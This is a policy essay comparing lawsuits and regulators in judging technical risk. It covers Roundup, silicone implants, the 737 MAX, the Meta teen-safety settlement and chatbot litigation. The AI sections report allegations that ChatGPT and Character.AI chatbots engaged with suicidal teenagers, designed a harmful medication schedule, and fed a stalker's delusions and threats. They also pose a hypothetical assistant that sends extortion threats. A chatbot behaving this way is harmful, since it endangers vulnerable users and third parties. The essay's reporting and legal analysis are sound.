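Jury verdicts on silicone and whooping cough vaccine can at least be checked against a scientific consensus, but there is no such consensus on the weedkiller Roundup. Monsanto introduced Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, in 1974. The German company Bayer took over the product and the lawsuits when it bought Monsanto in 2018.

In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". The EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer when people follow the instructions, and Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA. The two agencies differ partly because the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at any dose, while the EPA estimates the risk at the doses people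 actually receive.

Atmos' *Supreme Court Blocks Roundup Cancer Lawsuits* reports that the EPA was once concerned about kidney tumours in mice from the company's own study. The agency had reversed its position by 1991, though at least two members of its review committee refused to sign. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's latest cancer finding because it departed from the agency's own guidelines. The EPA told The Daily Signal that it was carrying out a new scientific review in 2026.

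About 200,000 people have made claims over Roundup, but only a couple of dozen cases have reached juries. About a dozen juries found that Roundup had caused the plaintiff's cancer, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), and others sided with the company. A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell, a Roundup user, $1.25 million, while a Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion in one case, most of it in punitive damages. Since scientists disagree, it is hard to say which juries were wrong. But a company that sells one product under one label cannot learn much from these results about how careful to be.

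In response to the lawsuits, Bayer removed glyphosate from the Roundup it sells for American homes and gardens, where many of the claims came from, and considered withdrawing it from farms as well. If the cancer agency's concern is justified at ordinary doses, the lawsuits protected gardeners from a risk the EPA had left in place, but if the EPA is right, they drove a useful product out of the residential market with no safety benefit.

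On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. Monsanto had argued that federal regulators, not "lay juries", should decide what goes on a label (Capriel 2026, *Monsanto Tells High Court US Law Trumps State Label Rules*). Federal pesticide law forbids states to require labelling "in addition to or different from" its own requirements. The majority reasoned that a manufacturer must use the label the EPA approved and cannot change it without permission, so a jury that demands a cancer warning is adding a requirement. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the law requires an adequate warning and that the EPA's approval is only a judgment that later evidence may prove wrong.

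The ruling blocks the plaintiffs' most successful argument, but The Regulatory Review notes that they can still sue on other grounds. In October 2026 a Missouri jury rejected claims of negligence, fraud and defective design. Bayer had already settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion. On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a further settlement of up to $7.25 billion, paid over as long as 21 years (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*). Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on a person's exposure, age and illness. Together, the settlements could cost Bayer more than $18 billion, though neither a court nor a regulator has resolved whether glyphosate causes cancer.

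### Screening the experts

American judges are supposed to keep unreliable science away from juries. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over a drug for morning sickness, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's testimony comes from sound scientific methods and fits the question in the case. It suggested that they consider

- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so,
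- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it,
- how often the method gives wrong answers, and
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

Many judges find scientific evidence hard to assess. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). About nine in ten approved of judges screening such evidence, but only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. Most understood peer review and general acceptance. Judges may have learned more since then.

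Strict screening of expert testimony would have kept weak claims about implants from juries, but it also makes courts more likely to reject valid claims. The first victims of a new hazard usually sue before anyone has published research on it. In 2018, the federal judge managing the Roundup cases thought the evidence was too equivocal to conclude firmly that glyphosate causes lymphoma. He still let three of the plaintiffs' experts testify because their methods were sound enough for a jury to weigh.

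Replacing juries with judges would probably change fewer verdicts than critics of lay juries expect. In a 1966 study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided roughly 4,000 civil cases that juries had tried. The judges agreed with the jury on who should win in 78% of them. But judge and jury may both have been wrong in cases where they agreed, and few of the cases depended on difficult science.

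A judge can also appoint experts who work for neither side. Two judges tried this in the implant litigation, and *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares the results.

| | Advisers in Oregon | National Science Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Time | 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | Over $2 million |
| Purpose | Help the judge rule on experts | Videotaped testimony for later trials |

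In Oregon litigation over silicone implants, Judge Robert Jones asked four scientists whether the plaintiffs' experts had used accepted methods and reliable data, and whether the data supported their conclusions. He also asked what other evidence could justify a conclusion if nobody had done good population studies. In December 1996 he excluded all testimony that implants cause immune disorders. *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants* (Sanders and Kaye, 1997) describes the ruling as making legal history. The epidemiologist advising him had thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists generally used sound methods, but Jones found their testimony unreliable on other grounds.

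The national panel combined the results of 20 studies and found no meaningful link between implants and connective tissue disease. The Institute of Medicine said the analysis was large enough to detect even a modest rise in risk. The panel cost far more in total than the Oregon advisers, but only about $75 per case, compared with more than $1,000 in Oregon.

Later independent reviews agreed with both groups. Hooper and colleagues still recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases, because good candidates are hard to find and supervising them takes a lot of work. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* reported that plaintiffs' lawyers also accused one member of the national panel of undisclosed contacts with a defendant. The company said the contacts concerned arthritis treatments. Cecil told CancerNetwork that in 1990 his team had found more articles calling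 for court-appointed experts than actual appointments.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A specialised agency can misjudge a technical risk too. In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Some of its officials responsible for pilot training did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development.

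In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

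The FAA had engineers, access to Boeing's documents and the power to refuse certification, none of which a jury has. It failed largely because it depended on Boeing to explain the new software. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers too, at least at first.

An agency's mistakes also spread further than a jury's. When the FAA wrongly certified the 737 MAX, hundreds of the aircraft entered service, whereas a wrong verdict decides only one case. But the FAA could also correct its mistake for every American airline with a single order, and it kept the plane grounded for 20 months. It is hard to say whether agencies or juries err more often, because a crash exposes a wrong approval, but people rarely find out when an agency wrongly rejects a product that would have helped them.

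### Judging an AI model

A court would find it harder to get useful expert advice on an AI model than the courts in the implant cases did on implants. Judge Jones could recruit medical scientists from universities, but many of the people who best understand the newest AI models work for the companies that make them or for competitors. The national panel took three years, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced the disputed model several times.

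There is also no settled standard of care. Developers use different tests and change them as their models improve. A court could compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors, but it doesn't have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios. A court could similarly find an AI company negligent for skipping an inexpensive safety test, even if no other company runs it.

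Causes are also harder to trace in AI. Mark Hood could find GM's defect by X-raying a switch, but engineers usually cannot identify the part of a model that produced a particular sentence. However, experts can repeat an AI failure in a way they could not repeat one woman's experience with implants. If the company has kept the version of the model that caused the harm, an expert can give it the same request ten thousand times and count how often its response is harmful.

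Courts may not always need to trace the cause of a failure, as Anat Lior's example of the driverless car at a red light suggests. Product liability law already lets juries infer a defect from the way a product failed. If the brakes of a new car fail in ordinary driving, the injured driver can often reach a jury without identifying the broken part, because brakes don't normally fail unless they are defective.

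Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend this malfunction doctrine to negligence claims against AI developers. It would apply when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect of it. Suppose an AI assistant that a man uses to pay his bills starts sending his neighbour threats and demanding money. The neighbour could take her case to a jury with only the messages as evidence of the developer's negligence. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, so this is not strict liability. Ramakrishnan would also let people sue for lost money or emotional harm in such cases, which negligence law often does not allow without a physical injury.

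He prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings other people. The malfunction doctrine could weaken that advantage if juries treated every malfunction as proof of carelessness. Suppose a careful developer has reduced seriously harmful replies to one in ten million conversations, and its chatbot holds a billion conversations a month. The chatbot would still produce 100 such replies a month, each of which could lead to a lawsuit. To judge the developer fairly, a jury would again need experts to explain the rate and what it would have cost to lower it.

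The doctrine would help most with behaviour that anyone can recognise as wrong. But a model that helps a criminal design a virus may give clear, polite answers that would be harmless if a medical researcher had asked for them. Jurors could not tell from the answers alone whether the developer should have blocked them. They would have to judge how well the developer had tested for misuse, and courts most lack independent experts and an agreed standard for questions of this kind.

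### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Even when courts judge risk accurately, lawsuits may not be worth their cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and his fellow economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argue that suits over widely sold products often do more harm than good. Companies already have reasons to make such products safe, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards. Insurance already covers many victims' losses. On average, moving a dollar from a company to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses, and in asbestos suits it cost about $1.38. Polinsky and Shavell also cite studies of several products that found little sign that lawsuits had made them safer.

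The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied to Polinsky and Shavell in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They think a handful of studies cannot support such a broad conclusion, and that markets and regulators work less well than Polinsky and Shavell assume. They also object to judging the law only by how many accidents it prevents and how cheaply it pays victims. In their view, the law also gives an injured person the right to hold the company that wronged her accountable, a right that neither insurance payments nor agency fines can give her.

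GM's ignition switch supports Goldberg and Zipursky on the weakness of markets and regulators, since customers and NHTSA had both missed the defect.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is also weaker for AI than for most widely sold products, because AI developers face fewer safety rules. Customers may put some pressure on developers. For example, parents who read about a chatbot encouraging suicide can cancel their subscriptions. But a hospital that criminals attack with the help of an AI model may never have been the developer's customer, and those who do pay for the model may be happy with it.

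## Social media and the part played by state attorneys general

Social media companies operated for years under few federal safety rules, as AI developers do now. States and thousands of families and school districts have sued them over harm to teenagers, and in 2026 the first of these cases ended in verdicts and a very large settlement. These cases allow the most recent comparison of lawsuits and regulators in a software industry.

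### From a leak to a lawsuit

Public evidence that social media might harm teenagers goes back at least to 2017. That year Britain's Royal Society for Public Health asked 1,479 people aged 14 to 24 about five platforms, and they rated Instagram the worst for their well-being. But the survey recorded only what young people felt, and nobody outside Meta knew what the company's researchers had found.

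In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Meta documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left the company. On a 2019 slide, Meta's researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. September 2021 is therefore a reasonable date to start counting from, though starting from the 2017 survey would add more than four years to every interval.

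In May 2021, before the Journal's first stories, 44 state attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plan for an Instagram for children under 13, according to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026). Facebook suspended the plan two weeks after those stories appeared, and in November a bipartisan group of attorneys general began to investigate Instagram.

Families followed with lawsuits within months. In January 2022 a Connecticut mother sued Meta and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over the suicide of her 11-year-old daughter. By October there were so many federal cases that they became a multidistrict litigation before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. A state judge in Los Angeles took charge of a parallel group of state cases.

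### A way around Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The families therefore had to argue that the product's design had hurt their children, regardless of what users posted on it.

Other grieving parents had shown that this could work. Their sons died in a speeding car in 2017, shortly after a passenger opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the car's speed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block the parents' suit, because they blamed the filter rather than a message.

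In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied this distinction to the families' complaints, feature by feature. She let the families sue over weak parental controls and age checks. But she ruled that Section 230 barred claims that the companies should have set default time limits or locked children out at night, because those measures would restrict what the companies published and when.

About thirty states had sued Meta in her court the month before. They accused it of misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms and of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. In a 2024 order published by FindLaw, the judge dismissed part of their case but let much of it go ahead. She thought the alleged years-long deception fell easily within state consumer-protection law.

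### What Washington did meanwhile

Congress did not pass a law on the subject. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and the Senate approved it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it.

The FTC could enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, but that law covers only children under 13. The agency began reviewing its rule under the act in 2019, and the new version took effect in June 2025. In May 2023 it also proposed changing an earlier order against Meta to stop the company from profiting from the data of anyone under 18. Meta went to court to challenge the agency's power to make that change.

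| Event | Date | Months after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| States begin investigation | November 2021 | 2 |
| Connecticut mother sues | January 2022 | 4 |
| States sue Meta in federal court | October 2023 | 25 |
| New FTC rule on under-13s takes effect | June 2025 | 45 |
| First jury verdicts | March 2026 | 54 |
| States settle with Meta | August 2026 | 59 |
| Deadline for Meta's main product changes | February 2027 | 65 |

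Lawsuits over social media were slow, but the states limited how Meta designed its apps for teenagers before any federal agency did.

### The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta separately in December 2023. His investigators had posed as children on Facebook and Instagram and received sexual messages from adults. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm.

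A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided the first case brought by an individual. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed them for her depression and her distress about her body. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as the defendants.

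She claimed negligent design, so she had to show that the companies took too little care in designing features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos, and that this was a substantial factor in her illness. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents about recruiting children. In one, Meta's staff wrote that winning over teenagers meant attracting them before their teens. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Meta blamed her illness on her troubled family life.

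The jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible, so Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed the next month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta is also challenging the New Mexico judgments.

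For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, $4.2 million is trivial. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and 2,000 verdicts of that size would cost it $8.4 billion. Trying that many cases would take a long time. The second trial with individual plaintiffs was due to begin only in late October, seven months after the first verdict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026). It is also the first such trial for Snap (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*, 2026).

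### The August 2026 settlement

The states' federal trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 with four of them: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. It ended on 26 August, when Meta settled with every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion the same day. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the main agreement within hours, after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

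The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) shows that the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, so the trial probably pushed Meta to settle. In June the judge had refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial. She had also ruled that, if the children's privacy act applied, Meta had not met its parental consent requirements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify.

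Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta estimated penalties in the states' case might reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. State consumer laws set a penalty for each violation, so the total becomes absurd when there are millions of teenage users, as it did with White Castle's $17 billion bill for fingerprint scans.

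The main restrictions apply by default to users under 18, and only a parent can relax them. They become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent rules.

| | Meta alone | If the three rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration | 5 years | Up to 10 years |

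According to PPC Land's (2026) clause-by-clause review of the agreement, videos of at least 22 minutes and messages don't count towards the two hours. Meta must also hide the number of likes, silence most notifications during school hours, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed in chronological order. Within a year it needs a way to estimate users' ages. If it uses commercially available methods, they may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults.

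Meta guaranteed the states about $12.1 billion over ten years. The states get about $5 billion more only if Meta's rivals accept similar rules and make comparable payments. About $460 million of the guaranteed money settles an unrelated dispute over Facebook data shared with other companies. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

The agreement became a court order, so a judge can enforce it. An independent auditor can examine Meta's data and internal documents, and reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but it does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* notes that a parent whose child gets around the time limit cannot sue to enforce the agreement. Families and school districts can still sue over their own injuries.

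### Who did the work

To some extent, the states followed private plaintiffs. Parents won the *Lemmon* ruling, families sued Meta almost two years before the states did, and K.G.M.'s lawyers persuaded a jury that the design of an app can be negligent.

But the states had begun to investigate before the Connecticut mother sued. They relied mostly on consumer-protection law, which did not require them to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. New Mexico also won its verdict a day before K.G.M. won hers.

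Every court-ordered change to Meta's products for teenagers came from a state's case. K.G.M. won only money, which Meta may not have to pay until its appeal is over. So the social media cases, like those over tobacco and opioids, are better evidence for lawsuits by governments than for lawsuits by injured people.

Discovery also helped the states. EPIC, a privacy group, says they relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained this way. Some of the evidence suggested that fines do not always deter large companies. The day before the settlement, the states' lawyers questioned an Instagram design director about a 2023 presentation on government regulation that he had helped write. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) quotes one slide: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He testified that he did not remember writing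 it.

The first important disclosure, however, came from Haugen's leak rather than from discovery. She released her documents before the families or the states had sued, and without them both might have sued much later.

### A third kind of enforcer

An attorney general has some of the powers of a private plaintiff and some of a regulator.

| | Injured person | Attorney general | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
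| Basis for acting | Injury to herself | Breach of state law | Powers in a statute |
| Usual payment | Her losses, sometimes punitive damages | Penalty per violation | Fine, often capped |
| Who has to comply | The company sued | The company sued | The whole industry |
| Public comment first | No | No | Usually, for a rule |

This combination avoids several obstacles that earlier plaintiffs met. A state doesn't have to persuade a judge that millions of teenagers have similar enough grievances for a class action, and Meta cannot use its terms of use to force the state into private arbitration. The state can also demand product changes as a condition of settling, which a law firm working for a share of the money has less reason to do. California has since used a similar approach against OpenAI.

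The Oakland settlement looks more like a regulation than a typical settlement. It defines what counts as a long video, sets permitted error rates for age checks and appoints an inspector. Settling also let the states get terms they might not have won at trial or by passing a law. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 barred the families from demanding time limits and night blocks. In 2025, federal judges struck down, on free speech grounds, laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for children's accounts. Meta gave up those defences when it agreed to the restrictions.

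Attorneys general have weaknesses too. They have many other duties, are not obliged to sue, and must consider their budgets. Meta's lawyers wrote the possible $5 billion into the agreement as a payment to the states if Meta's competitors come under the same rules. This gives the states a financial reason to sue TikTok and YouTube, or to legislate against them, whether or not the rules help teenagers.

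Other states settled early for at most about $60 per resident, while New Mexico's two awards come to about $440 per resident, though it could lose on appeal. Torrez told Fortune (2026) that the national agreement is weaker than what his state won in court, which includes a ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between Meta's AI chatbots and minors.

### Objections to the result

The scientific case against social media is weaker than the size of the settlement suggests. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The National Academies of Sciences, which advises the US government, reviewed the research in 2023 and could not conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. An average effect near zero could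 still hide serious harm to a small group, and surveys like these can't separate cause from effect very well, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

Meta may have had better evidence. In a court filing made public in November 2025, lawyers for school districts said that the company ran an experiment in 2020 in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and later said its method was flawed. Outsiders could have judged whether the method was flawed if they had seen the results.

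A regulator writing a rule would have had to justify a limit of two hours rather than one or three. Neither the states nor Meta had to, and no jury considered the question. Teenagers who find friends or help online had no formal chance to object.

The payment is also small beside Meta's income. The law scholar Carolina Rossini puts it at roughly 1% of the company's expected revenue over the decade in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, estimates that each year's instalment equals about ten days of profit. These comparisons are less damning than they sound, because deterrence depends on what Meta earned from the conduct in question, and teenagers are only some of its users. But nobody has published what Meta earned from that conduct, so we can't tell whether it lost money by designing its apps as it did.

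The restrictions may cost Meta more than the settlement payment if teenagers spend less time on its apps. Teenagers may spend that time on TikTok instead, since the agreement binds only Meta. The company published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, so that it would not be at a disadvantage as the only one with them. Other critics think the agreement leaves too much of the design unchanged. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, who points out that the agreement does not remove the endless feed.

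The public will also learn less than it would have from a full trial. Rossini notes that much of the evidence will now stay partly hidden, and the auditor's full reports go only to the states, while the public gets summaries. In 1998, Minnesota's attorney general insisted on getting the tobacco companies' documents, but the states did not obtain a comparable archive this time.

King expects the case to affect AI developers, who she thinks will not have five to seven years to work out how to treat children. The agreement itself does little to hurry them, because its list of new competitors that might have to follow the same rules excludes AI chatbots.

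### Countries that made rules instead

Regulators abroad moved faster. Britain's data protection authority wrote a code that requires online services to give children strong privacy settings by default, and companies had to comply by 2 September 2021, days before the Journal's first story. That summer Instagram began making young teenagers' new accounts private, and YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s. Both made these changes in the United States too. They did not both credit the code, but the timing suggests it influenced them.

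Australia went much further. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law banning social media accounts for under-16s, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, eight months before Meta settled with the American states. It applies to ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, so no company could object that its rivals were still allowed to sign up children. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

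That number does not show that Australian teenagers are better off, or even that they have stopped using social media, since some will have opened new accounts with a false age. The law is also blunter than the American settlement. A 15-year-old cannot have an account, even for ten minutes a day, and parents cannot allow it. The government passed the bill so quickly that the public had only one day to send comments to the senators examining it. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, which Meta earns in about an hour and a half.

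The European Union can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta is roughly $12 billion, about as much as the states' guaranteed payments for the whole decade. PPC Land reports that the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in April 2026 for failing to keep children under 13 off its platforms, and in July for addictive design. Preliminary findings do not oblige a company to change anything, so the American states were the first to obtain a binding order on Instagram's design.

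## Lawsuits and regulators in the first AI cases

American families began suing over chatbots and self-harm before any American agency acted on the problem. Both responses can fairly be timed from March 2023, when a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking with a chatbot on the app Chai. Italy's regulator, the Garante, had already acted in February 2023, ordering the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile adults.

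### Garcia's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months before his suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and a breach of Florida's consumer-protection law.

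The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service whose output the First Amendment protects as speech. In May 2025 she let most of the claims go ahead. She separated the design of the app from the content of its conversations, much as the appeals court in *Lemmon* had separated Snapchat's speed filter from its users' messages. Garcia could bring product liability claims over design defects, such as weak age checks, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

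Conway let the company assert its users' free speech rights but did not yet accept that the chatbot's output was speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She left that question for a later stage of the case, so the title of one commentary, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, overstates what she decided about speech.

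If a higher court protects chatbot output as speech, regulators could have as much trouble as families who sue, because the First Amendment limits statutes as well as damages. Such a ruling would not end every case. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks notes that the Constitution does not protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. A critic of the suits argues in the same article that people should be able to create works without fearing liability for what a tiny fraction of the audience does.

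Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, 15 months after she sued, and kept the terms private. The settlement left the question unresolved because no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so judges elsewhere can disagree with it.

### The Raine family and GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They alleged that OpenAI could block conversations about self-harm, as it blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. They also alleged that its systems had detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not stop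 them.

OpenAI answered the Raine lawsuit in November by saying that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also argued he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years. Meta made a similar argument about K.G.M.'s family life and lost. But both sides in the Raine case have a complete written record to argue from, which smokers and asbestos workers never had.

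The family also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week so it could release the model in May 2024, a day before a Google event. A later suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, repeats the charge. According to Fortune (2025), that suit also alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "personally overrode safety objections" and that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the release knowing testing had been cut short.

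No court has decided whether any of this is true, though discovery could settle much of it.

### From one case to thirty-three

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in November 2025, according to Batt and Dinçer's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases for pretrial work in San Francisco, though Daily Journal put the number at 13 in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The combined cases are Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431, a California procedure that works like federal multidistrict litigation.

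Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines and the bank acting for the murdered woman's estate opposed it. Coordination saves the parties from arguing over the same documents in every case, but the first family to sue can lose its head start. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge, Ethan Schulman, took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only around the start of August, almost a year after the Raines sued.

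The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None appears to have reached a jury, and no first trial date seems to have been announced.

Schulman has to address whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service", as quoted in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If he agrees with OpenAI, the families would probably lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence, so the answer affects how hard the cases are to win more than whether they can continue.

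Most of the people in the early cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion that covered eight of the cases. Five involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four also relied on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself. Plaintiffs can therefore use standards that legislatures wrote long before chatbots existed.

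More recent lawsuits allege other kinds of injury. The parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Two people who sued in October 2026 say months of conversation made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law (2026), the campaigning legal organisation representing them, reports that both are recovering.

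The estate of the man who killed his mother has also sued OpenAI, in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the related state case did not justify dismissing or pausing the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling allows both cases to proceed at the same time but does not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

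### A court order in four days

One private plaintiff quickly got a binding order against OpenAI. A woman sued anonymously on 9 April 2026, saying her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. She alleged the chatbot had fed his delusions, written false clinical reports that called her dangerous, and encouraged him to send her death threats. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she expected him to start harassing her again.

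According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn granted a temporary restraining order on 13 April. OpenAI had to give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, four days later, whereas most plaintiffs wait months for their first documents. It also had to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May.

The order covered only one user and required no change to the model. OpenAI had already suspended that user's account on 8 April, the day before the woman sued, so Kahn only stopped the company from restoring it. She was also unusually well placed to get the order, because she could identify the person who threatened her and show that the danger was immediate. Someone worried about what an unknown criminal might do with ChatGPT could do neither.

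Her complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day after reviewing logs that named the people he was targeting.

### What public bodies did about chatbots

The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, 11 months after Garcia sued. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested for and limited harm to children. But this kind of inquiry is a study and doesn't oblige a company to change its product.

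State legislatures went further, requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who mention suicide. New York's law took effect in November 2025, two months before Garcia's settlement, and California's took effect in January 2026. These were probably the first binding American rules on how chatbot companies handle self-harm.

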